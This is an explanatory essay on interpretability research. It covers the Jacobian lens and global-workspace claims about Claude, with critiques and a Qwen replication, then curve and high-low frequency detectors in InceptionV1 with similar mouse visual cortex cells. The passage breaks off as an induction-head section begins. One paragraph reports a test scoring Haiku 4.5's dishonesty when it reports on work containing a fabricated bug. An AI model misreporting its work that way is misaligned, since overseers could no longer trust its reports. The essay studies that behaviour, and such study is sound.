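The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists largely of specialised processors for jobs such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which sends it to all the processors. In this theory, a person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace. People can therefore describe a face they are looking at, remember it and make plans that involve it, but they can't do the same with the signals that keep them upright.

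In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) describe the version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Its best-known prediction is ignition, in which activity in the prefrontal cortex and many connected areas suddenly grows and sustains itself about 250 milliseconds after someone sees something. If the image is too faint, a small wave of activity dies away instead. An image exactly at the threshold sometimes ignites the workspace and sometimes doesn't, with little in between. The workspace also has a very limited capacity, so attending to one thing can stop a person from noticing another.

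Neuroscientists disagree about whether global workspace theory is right. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test designed with supporters of this theory and of a rival, integrated information theory. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images while researchers recorded their brain activity. Workspace theorists had predicted a second ignition when an image disappeared, but the researchers mostly didn't find one. The prefrontal cortex also carried less information about some aspects of the images than the theory required. One of the rival theory's main predictions also failed. So even if Claude matched global workspace theory perfectly, that would show only that it fits one disputed account of consciousness.

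Gurnee and colleagues make a narrower claim about access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

### The Jacobian lens

Neuroscientists usually find out whether someone is conscious of something by asking them, so Gurnee and colleagues started with reportability. For each word, they wanted to find the direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to say it, immediately or later.

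An older tool, the logit lens, does something similar. A transformer ends by multiplying its last residual stream vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works well near the end of the network but less well earlier on, because the remaining layers change how information is encoded.

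The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds an estimate of what the remaining layers do. If researchers nudge the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ very slightly, the final-layer vectors at that token and later ones also shift slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix that converts the nudge into the shift. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians for a thousand prompts and averaged them over prompts, over starting tokens $t$ and over all the tokens $t'$ from there on:

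$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, which rescale the vector, score every token and turn the scores into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

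The averaging separates what a direction generally means from how the model uses it in a particular text. Suppose that nudging one direction raises the score of "8" by 3 and "spider" by 1 in a question about legs. In a text about webs, it raises "silk" by 3 and "spider" by 2, and in a text about bites, it raises "venom" by 3 and "spider" by 3. Averaged over the three texts, "spider" gains 2 and each of the other words gains 1. The direction therefore counts as a "spider" direction, although in each text another word gains at least as much.

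An earlier method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix to predict the model's final output from each layer. The matrix learns to associate web-spinning animals and legs with the answer "8", so it tends to skip the intermediate step, "spider". The Jacobian measures only the effect of a tiny change in a layer's activations, so it is less likely to pick up such associations.

Each token in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that combine only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the closest such combination, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

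### From reportable to useful for reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues list five properties of conscious information. People can report it, bring it to mind deliberately, reason with it and use it for many tasks, and it makes up only a small part of what the brain processes. The researchers chose the J-lens vectors for the first property, then tested whether these vectors had the other four.

Most of the paper's causal tests are swaps. If an activation contains 3 units of "soccer" and 0.2 of "rugby", a swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When asked to think of a sport, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer" before the swap and "Rugby" after it. This is close to what one would expect from how the lens was built.

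A better test used concept vectors made without the lens, much like Lindsey's "bread" vector. Typically, only 6–7% of such a vector's variance lay in the J-space. But when the researchers scaled the J-space part and the rest of the vector to the same strength, swapping the J-space part brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

To test deliberate control, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top J-lens reading at many layers was "orange". When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. Telling Claude to ignore a concept also made the concept appear sometimes, but less often than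 telling Claude to think about it.

The experiments on reasoning are more surprising. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens readings, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

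Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the first swap worked only because the "spider" vector contains a bit of "8", both swaps should start to work at about the same depth. The researchers also made vectors for the hidden concepts without the lens and split them, as before, into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the J-space at its original values, so most of the effect of swapping the rest had also passed through the J-space.

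In longer calculations, the results of the steps appeared in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reached the top of Opus 4.5's readings first, "42" a little later, and "49" only in the final layers.

To test whether the model uses the same vector for many tasks, the researchers replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector on prompts about capitals, languages and continents, using the same edit each time. Swaps of this kind across countries, months, animals and number words worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that single-token vectors don't capture.

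### What Claude can do without the J-space

Workspace theorists expect well-practised tasks to run without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages, including one in Spanish, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
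| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Correct | Correct |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all the tasks, but swapping it affected only some of them. The swap covered only the question, so the passage still provided plenty of evidence that the language was Spanish. However, Claude had the same evidence when it answered the question about currency, and that answer changed.

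Another experiment used the character count of a line of text, which a model needs to break lines in the right place. When Claude just continued the text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings, and replacing any number in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never had to write one, and the swap changed its answer from F to S.

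Finally, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token over a range of layers, except those for words Claude was about to say. When the range was wide, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Claude could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It became worse than unmodified Haiku 4.5 at analogies, translation, summaries, trivia and sonnets. Performance on mathematical word problems fell less when Claude wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

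This fits a division between flexible and automatic thinking, but it also fits a simpler one. In nearly all the tasks where Claude's performance held up, the answer was already in the prompt or among a few fixed options, whereas the tasks where it dropped required Claude to produce something new. It isn't obvious that answering a trivia question takes more deliberate thought than answering a multiple-choice question about medicine or law. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

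### How much it holds and where it works

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations at any layer. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but many are near-synonyms or aspects of one idea. When Claude read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present in the J-space at any moment across all the relevant layers, and only one or two at a single layer. But when it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present soon after the list began, including ones it hadn't read yet, so Claude was apparently representing the category. The animals were no longer present after Claude read a few colour words.

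Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into three bands. Up to about 38% of its depth, the J-lens gives mostly noise. From there to about 92%, it gives abstract concepts that persist from token to token, and they call this band the workspace. In the last layers, it mostly gives the next word. They found similar boundaries when they compared the geometry of the J-lens vectors at different layers, which formed three blocks in Sonnet 4.5.

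The lack of readings in the early layers might be a fault of the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) treats the J-lens as a linear approximation to the average of the model's future final-layer vectors, and uses the approximation's errors to explain why the lens fails in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues also consider this kind of failure possible, but an ignition experiment, described below, gives them evidence for the boundary at 38% that doesn't depend on the lens.

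### Nanda's four claims and the replication on Qwen

Anthropic invited three responses to the paper and published them together. In one of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, separates four claims:

- The scientific claim is that models have a "cognitive space" in which they store some intermediate results. Nanda finds the evidence for this overwhelming.
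- The methodological claim is that both lenses can find this space and that the J-lens is better at it. Nanda accepts this too.
- The pragmatic claim is that the J-lens is useful in practice. Nanda is partly persuaded, and expects it to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.
- The philosophical claim is that the space resembles a global workspace. Nanda takes no strong position on this and finds it the least interesting of the four.

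Nanda argues that one could expect such a space without any theory of consciousness. A model that answers two-step questions in one pass has to store the intermediate result somewhere. If many circuits produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, sharing one direction is efficient, just as it is for programmers to agree on a data format. Since a model sometimes has to output "basketball", it makes sense for that direction to be related to the one that produces the word.

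A separate team of Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated much of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different family. They used essentially the same method but computed the lens from only 25 prompts.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying | Moderate success |
| Blocks of similar layers | Present but less clean, with four or five bands instead of three |
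| Intermediate concepts in multilingual tasks | Replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated because the test accepted only one answer |
| Two-step factual questions | Ambiguous |
| Rhyming poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The results on two-step questions are ambiguous because the hidden concept and the answer can be closely related, as France and Paris are. Swapping the hidden concept did change Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer always worked better. Qwen might therefore have no separate step that represents France. It could get Paris directly by combining a general representation of "Frenchness" with the information that the question is about a capital. The "France" vector would then work only because it overlaps with the "Paris" vector. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer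 were so easy that they can't distinguish these explanations. In Claude, the difference in depth between the two kinds of swap is good evidence against the overlap explanation.

Nanda suggests that the failures on poetry and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen's weaker abilities. Either is plausible, but these were among the more striking demonstrations in Claude, along with two-step recall. The findings that a J-space exists and that it affects what a model says have replicated so far, but the evidence that models reason through it still comes mostly from Claude.

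The replication also found something nobody had predicted from workspace theory. On ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be from a poem, Qwen's readings included Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. The result is preliminary, since steering may simply have damaged the model, but it came from looking at the readings without a particular hypothesis.

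### Other open models

The J-lens is now easy to run on other models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers it for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and the top reading for a Qwen model answering the question about legs is "spiders". *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for models with up to 122 billion parameters. Both resources make replication easier, but a sensible reading on one prompt doesn't show that the model uses the concept.

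*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the clearest negative result. It compared how well the J-lens and the logit lens predicted the model's next token. The logit lens predicted it better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More data, different settings and a correction for common words didn't change this.

The J-lens did worse at predicting the next token, but that isn't really its purpose, since a reading of "spider" is useful precisely when the next token is "8". It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is harder to dismiss. The author, who describes themselves as a beginner, tested readings but not swaps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and the models tested are tiny compared with Claude. The result is a good reason to doubt that the J-lens is better in every model, but it is weak evidence about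 whether large models have a workspace.

### Was the result built in?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2026) that the whole study is circular. Scientists infer what people are conscious of from what they report. If a theory then identifies consciousness with whatever is available for report, no evidence can contradict its predictions. Hoel thinks Anthropic has done this by defining the J-space through reportability, and that the other properties follow almost automatically. Information that strongly affects what a model says will of course affect its later layers, which could be all that "broadcast" means here.

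The mathematics of the lens supports part of this objection. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three numbers:

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two numbers, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how much of the effect remains after averaging over later tokens ($\rho_\tau$) and then over contexts ($\rho_c$). If a nudge moves the final vectors one way in half of all contexts and equally far the opposite way in the other half, the effects cancel, so $\rho_c$ is 0 and the lens misses the direction. The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, persist through a text and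 are the same in different contexts. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed this bias in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, and they take no position on whether the result is a global workspace.

This weakens some of the evidence from Claude. Gurnee and colleagues found that the MLP in the next layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, which they interpret as broadcasting. But a method that selects directions with large effects on later layers is likely to find directions that those layers amplify. The same bias toward persistent directions helps explain why "orange" stays visible while Claude copies a sentence. The small share of variance isn't evidence of a bottleneck either, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost any share.

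Other results could easily have gone against the theory. The definition of the lens does not require that replacing "Spanish" with "French" will turn pesetas into francs and leave the continuation in Spanish. If the J-lens only found directions with a strong influence on the output, the continuation should have changed too. The definition also does not require numbers to appear when Claude needs the first letter of a count but not when it breaks a line. The "France" experiment succeeded in fewer than half of its trials at normal strength, so success was not guaranteed.

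Gurnee and colleagues also derived a new prediction. If Claude reasons with things it might say, training it to say different things when asked to reflect should change how it acts when nobody asks. They trained Haiku 4.5 only on written reflections about principles such as honesty. Its dishonesty score on a separate test, in which it had to report on work containing a fabricated bug, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Nanda points out that other ideas about how models work could have motivated the same experiment, so its success doesn't favour the workspace theory in particular.

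Hoel's objection is therefore right about verbal report and partly right about broadcasting, but it doesn't explain the results on reasoning and selectivity. It would also apply to selectivity if researchers defined an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest in passing, because no experiment could then show that an automatic task needs the J-space.

Hoel also criticises the three bands of layers. The last layers contain the most directly reportable information, yet Anthropic excludes them from the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they chose this boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and have no principled definition of it. Hoel also cites an analysis of open models by someone at the company Prime Intellect, in which the three clean blocks don't appear, but notes that it isn't an exact replication. Nanda's results on Qwen point the same way,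 and Gurnee and colleagues say the transitions are more gradual in some models. The sharp three-part structure is probably not a general feature of language models. This weakens the comparison with the brain more than the claim about working memory, since the swaps don't depend on sharp boundaries.

### Ignition, recurrence and modules

Dehaene and Naccache welcome the paper as a landmark but also list what is missing. As the theory's developers, they have a stake in its success. After their first draft asked for evidence of ignition, Anthropic ran an experiment to test for it. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the network's depth, they stayed close to those for one country as the proportions changed, then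 switched abruptly to those for the other.

This switch resembles ignition and doesn't depend on the J-lens. But the whole activation switched, and at least 90% of its variance lies outside the J-space. The J-space differed only in becoming sharp somewhat sooner. Other researchers had already found similar abrupt boundaries in the middle layers of language models. The experiment therefore shows that Claude settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous word, but not that this happens because the word enters a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache do not yet consider ignition fully demonstrated.

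The brain's workspace also depends on recurrence, since signals travel back and forth between areas and keep a thought active. In a transformer, each token's computation passes through the layers once, in one direction. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a deep stack of layers can imitate a limited number of recurrent steps, and that a model can continue its reasoning from the text it has already written. Dehaene and Naccache accept that both points reduce the difference, but they still see an important contrast because a brain remains active without input, while a transformer only responds to it.

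Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, look at how the parts are organised. They think the paper gives strong evidence for a "privileged set" of representations that Claude can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single "stream", with shared mechanisms that control what gets in and what happens to it next. The lens picks out influential vectors, which might have little else in common. A full workspace would also need separate modules to connect, and Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't found any. Without modules, it is unclear what "global" broadcasting would mean.

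The best evidence for a stream is a small group of attention heads that copy J-space content from one token to another. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that did this most, Claude's reports of injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads had no such effect. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the heads might carry only parts of the J-space. They remain highly uncertain whether language models have subjective experiences, but conclude that the results modestly increase the chance that they do.

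The features that would distinguish a global workspace from an ordinary shared working memory are thus the ones with the least support. The theory has still led to experiments that researchers might not otherwise have tried. In one, based on a method for separating conscious from automatic responses, Claude read a text that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Ablating "France" in the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude answer "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country. Another experiment, based on a form of learning that seems to require awareness in people, used word sequences in which the first word determined the last. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word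 when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

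## Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in image models

The five cases so far started from theories about minds and brains. This is the first data-first case. It began with InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers had already trained to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds. In 2020 and 2021, a team at OpenAI examined its neurons one by one and published the results in *Distill*, an online journal.

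In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared the project to early work with microscopes. They made three claims they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, the weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they named universality. So the team had a theory about what kind of thing it would find, but few expectations about what particular neurons would respond to. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), the same group sorted the neurons of the first five layers into types, such as edge detectors and texture detectors.

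### How the team examined a neuron

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies each neuron's weights at every position in the image. At one position, a neuron's activation is

$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{c}\sum_{p} w_{c,p}\,x_{c,p}\Big)$$

Here $x_{c,p}$ is the activation of an earlier neuron $c$ at a nearby position $p$, $w_{c,p}$ is the weight on it, and $b$ is a constant. If the neuron takes input from a window of 5 by 5 positions, it has 25 weights for each earlier neuron. Researchers can display those 25 weights as a small picture showing where the earlier neuron excites the later one and where it inhibits it.

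To find out what a neuron responds to, the team began with feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Everything in the final image is there because it excited the neuron, but the image shows only the extreme case. The team therefore also looked at photographs that activated the neuron to different degrees. Many of the photographs that most excite one curve detector show clocks, so judging by those photographs alone, it could be a clock detector. Drawn images help distinguish the two possibilities, because researchers can draw a curve without a clock.

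### The evidence for curve detectors

The best-studied neurons are ten curve detectors in a layer called mixed3b. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The images contain curves |
| Photographs | Strong activations come from curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones from less perfect curves |
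| Drawn curves | The neurons respond near their preferred orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated photographs | As the image turns, one neuron's activation fades and the next one's rises |
| Incoming weights | The weights amount to a method for detecting curves |
| Outgoing weights | Later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected |
| Weights written by hand | An artificial version behaves much like the original |

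In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested one of the ten curve detectors in more detail. Cammarata sorted over 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The strongest activations came from images labelled as curves. But strong activations are very rare, and the neuron responded weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves.

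The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on 90 images and 100 on one other, that last image supplies 100/190, or 53%, of its total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the curve detector's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that set the neuron off by mistake.

Labelling errors are plausible, because Cammarata began to see afterimages and missed faint curves. The team found the missed curves by visualising which earlier features had excited the neuron. However, many of those features are curve and line detectors, so the visualisation may show a clean curve where the photograph has only a rough one. A second person who didn't know the hypothesis could have checked the labels.

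Another experiment tested the hypothesis more strictly. If the neurons responded to any shape with the right orientation, a sharp angle should excite them as much as a curve. The researchers drew a series of shapes that gradually changed from angles to curves, and the maximum activation rose as the shapes became rounder. Some drawn curves raised activation to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are rather fragile.

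### Building a curve from smaller pieces

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. Two layers before mixed3b, some neurons respond to small curves, and others to lines with shorter lines sticking out of them. The next layer has larger curve detectors, but they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The detectors in mixed3b combine these early curve detectors with line detectors, and no longer respond to the opposite curves.

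Between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. In a made-up example with three points, each matching piece adds 2, each opposing piece subtracts 2, and $b$ is −3. A full curve then gives 6 − 3 = 3. A single piece gives 2 − 3 = −1 and a full opposing curve gives −6 − 3 = −9, both of which the network sets to zero. For a later detector with another orientation, the whole pattern of weights is rotated.

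This reading leaves out a nonlinear step. The real connection passes through a small intermediate layer, and the team multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the nonlinearity between them. The reading also leaves out many smaller weights whose role the team doesn't understand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the simplified account is enough by writing the weights by hand. Their artificial neurons approximated the trained ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the method can detect curves, though drawn curves are much simpler than the photographs InceptionV1 normally processes.

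### What the team borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already found cells in the visual cortex of monkeys that respond to curves, and the drawn curves in the *Distill* work were modelled on experiments with such cells. Measuring how a response changes as a stimulus rotates is also a standard method in neuroscience. The neuroscientist Brian Wandell had stressed to the team the importance of such measurements and of studying families of neurons. The study therefore drew on existing knowledge for its stimuli and its label, as the theory-first cases did.

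In the grid-cell studies, researchers chose a training target that largely determined whether grids would appear. Nobody trained InceptionV1 to detect curves, so its curve detectors are better evidence that the image-classification task and the photographs are enough to produce them.

### High-low frequency detectors

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. It is high in fur and small print, and low in a blurred background. While cataloguing the early layers, the team found fifteen neurons that respond to high frequency on one side of their window and low frequency on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) gives examples such as a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background, or the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen.

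The team had not expected such neurons and at first found them confusing. They make sense in retrospect, because a camera often focuses on an object and blurs what is behind it, so a change in frequency can mark the object's edge. Psychologists had reported in the 1980s that people tend to see the higher-frequency region of an image as the object. A theory-first study could have started from that result, but the team found the detectors by looking through the neurons.

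There are at least two ways to build such a detector. The network could combine parts that already have an orientation, or it could place parts without one side by side. The weights favour the second design. The strongest inputs to all fifteen detectors fall into the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for high frequencies and one for low. The researchers checked this by approximating the weights of each detector as

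$$w_{c,p} \approx h_c\,s_p + l_c\,t_p$$

The numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$ measure how much neuron $c$ contributes to the high- and low-frequency groups, and are the same for all the detectors. The spatial patterns $s_p$ and $t_p$ differ between detectors, and within each detector they are nearly opposite. Suppose $s_p$ is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and $t_p$ is the reverse. Fine detail on the left and blur on the right then give 1 + 1 = 2. Fine detail on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0. Blur on the left and fine detail on the right give −1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU sets to zero.

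When the researchers tested the two groups on drawn wave patterns, the groups' responses varied with frequency but little with orientation. In the next layer, eight of the 20 neurons most strongly connected to the detectors help detect boundaries. Many of them respond much the same way whichever side has the finer detail.

Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, and candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places. In three other networks, the detectors were again built from a high-frequency and a low-frequency part. InceptionV1 has a narrow layer at this point that could by itself have forced the weights into two groups, but the same groups appeared in networks without such a layer.

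Both the effect and the mechanism therefore replicated in other models, though the same team did the replications. In 2020, Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". The later article adds matching examples but doesn't estimate how often newly trained networks develop these detectors. The sweep of 11,000 networks did estimate this for grid cells.

### Similar cells in mouse visual cortex

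In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues raised the possibility that artificial networks could predict features that biologists would later find in brains, and wrote that a successful prediction would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate for such a prediction.

A possible match appeared two years later, in a conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, 2022). The full study followed as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Neuroscience* as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026). It was not designed to test the prediction. Ding and colleagues wanted to know how much an image can change without weakening a neuron's response, and they wanted to find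 out without deciding in advance which changes to try. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex.
2. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's responses.
3. They used these networks to create the most exciting image for a neuron, and then 20 images that differed as much as possible from one another but still had a predicted response of at least 85% of the maximum.
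4. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

On average, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the most exciting image, fairly close to the prediction. Images made by altering the most exciting image in random directions produced much weaker responses, even though they were closer to it.

For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same across the 20 images, while the other looked like different crops from a single texture. New images built this way produced 86% of the response to the varied images, compared with 31% for images that were all texture. In about three quarters of neurons, the textured part had a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part.

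The researchers then tested boundaries by filling outlines of birds with striped patterns. Nearly all neurons responded most strongly to an image with a boundary. That boundary was defined by frequency alone for 39.2% of neurons, by the direction of the stripes alone for 21.6%, and by both for 38.3%.

### How close the match is

The mouse cells and the artificial neurons both respond to fine detail beside coarser patterns, and both respond at many object boundaries. But the mouse cells are more selective about the patterns. The two groups of neurons that feed InceptionV1's detectors respond to high or low frequencies in general, whereas a mouse cell's response fell to 55% when Ding and colleagues replaced its fixed part with random pieces of photographs, and to 74% when they used another cell's texture. The two sides matter about equally in InceptionV1, but removing the textured part weakened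 the mouse cells' responses much more than removing the fixed part.

The evidence on frequency is also less direct than the evidence for two parts. The experiment with striped birds was done only in the predictive networks, not in mice. In another test in these networks, the frequency of each part correlated only weakly with the predicted response (medians of −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the textured part). A convolutional network might also introduce a frequency preference that the mouse neurons don't have, especially since the mice saw photographs from ImageNet, the collection used to train InceptionV1. This is less likely because simulated cells of the classic kinds showed almost no frequency preference under the same procedure.

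Ding and colleagues did not compare mouse cells with individual InceptionV1 neurons, though they write in their discussion that their mouse result "closely parallels" the artificial detectors. The abstract of a 2025 version of the preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system, but the published abstract leaves this out. A direct comparison would be fairly easy to start: researchers could create 20 varied images for each of InceptionV1's fifteen detectors and check whether one side of the image stays fixed.

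The projects weren't completely separate, since Olah and colleagues thanked Sophia Sanborn, who co-authored the mouse study, for discussing links with neuroscience. Still, the mouse cells emerged from a broad search, which makes the resemblance more convincing than if the team had searched only for high-low frequency detectors. The match is partial and concerns what the cells respond to. Nobody has shown that mouse cortex builds these detectors from separate high- and low-frequency parts, so the mechanism has not replicated.

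The cells' purpose is uncertain too. In a press release from the University of Göttingen, Andreas Tolias, one of the study's leaders, describes their signals as the kind needed to separate an object from its background. Some behavioural studies suggest that mice use texture to do this. But *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that mice were very poor at picking out figures that moved against their background and resorted to memorising textures, while humans, macaques and mouse lemurs picked out the figures easily. Ding and colleagues say their findings still need testing in other species, including primates.

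### Early layers and matters of judgement

Curves and frequency changes are unusually convenient to study because researchers can draw them and trace the circuit back to the pixels in a few steps. Neurons are harder to label even one layer after the curve detectors. One neuron there seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also had confusing responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans. Cammarata and colleagues use this neuron as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. Deeper in the network, some neurons respond to things as unrelated as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

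Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months, although they say they had understood the basics at first glance. Most of the later work therefore tested an impression the team already had, and the same people chose the tests and judged the results. Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are easy to falsify, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The account could have failed on the drawn angles or the handwritten weights, but outsiders have rarely tried to refute it.

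Later work has extended the catalogue of curve detectors. The original ten left gaps in the range of orientations, and neurons that respond to two orientations only partly filled them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns features from activations without labels, to the same network and found additional curve detectors in the gaps. This replication with another method supports the claim that the detectors form a complete family. The original team had examined neurons one at a time and so missed some of the features it was looking for. By 2024 curve detectors were an established idea, so the search for the missing ones was partly theory-first.

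## Induction heads and in-context learning

Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, was part of a team at Anthropic that reverse-engineered language models in a similar way. In 2021 the team described attention heads that continue repeated text and named them induction heads. The finding was data-first because the team traced the connections between heads before forming a hypothesis about what the heads did. The later claim that these heads explain most in-context learning was much broader.

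In-context learning means using information in the prompt without changing the weights. Researchers use the term for two abilities. One is few-shot learning, in which a model reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and continues with "Cairo". The other is predicting ordinary text better as the text goes on. Researchers measure this with the loss, which for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Much of the later disagreement came from treating these two abilities as one.

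### The algorithm, token by token

Suppose a model reads "Mira Voss phoned and Mira" and predicts "Voss". The pattern is A B … A, so the model predicts B. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and leaves a note about what it found:

| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
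| 1 | Mira | none |
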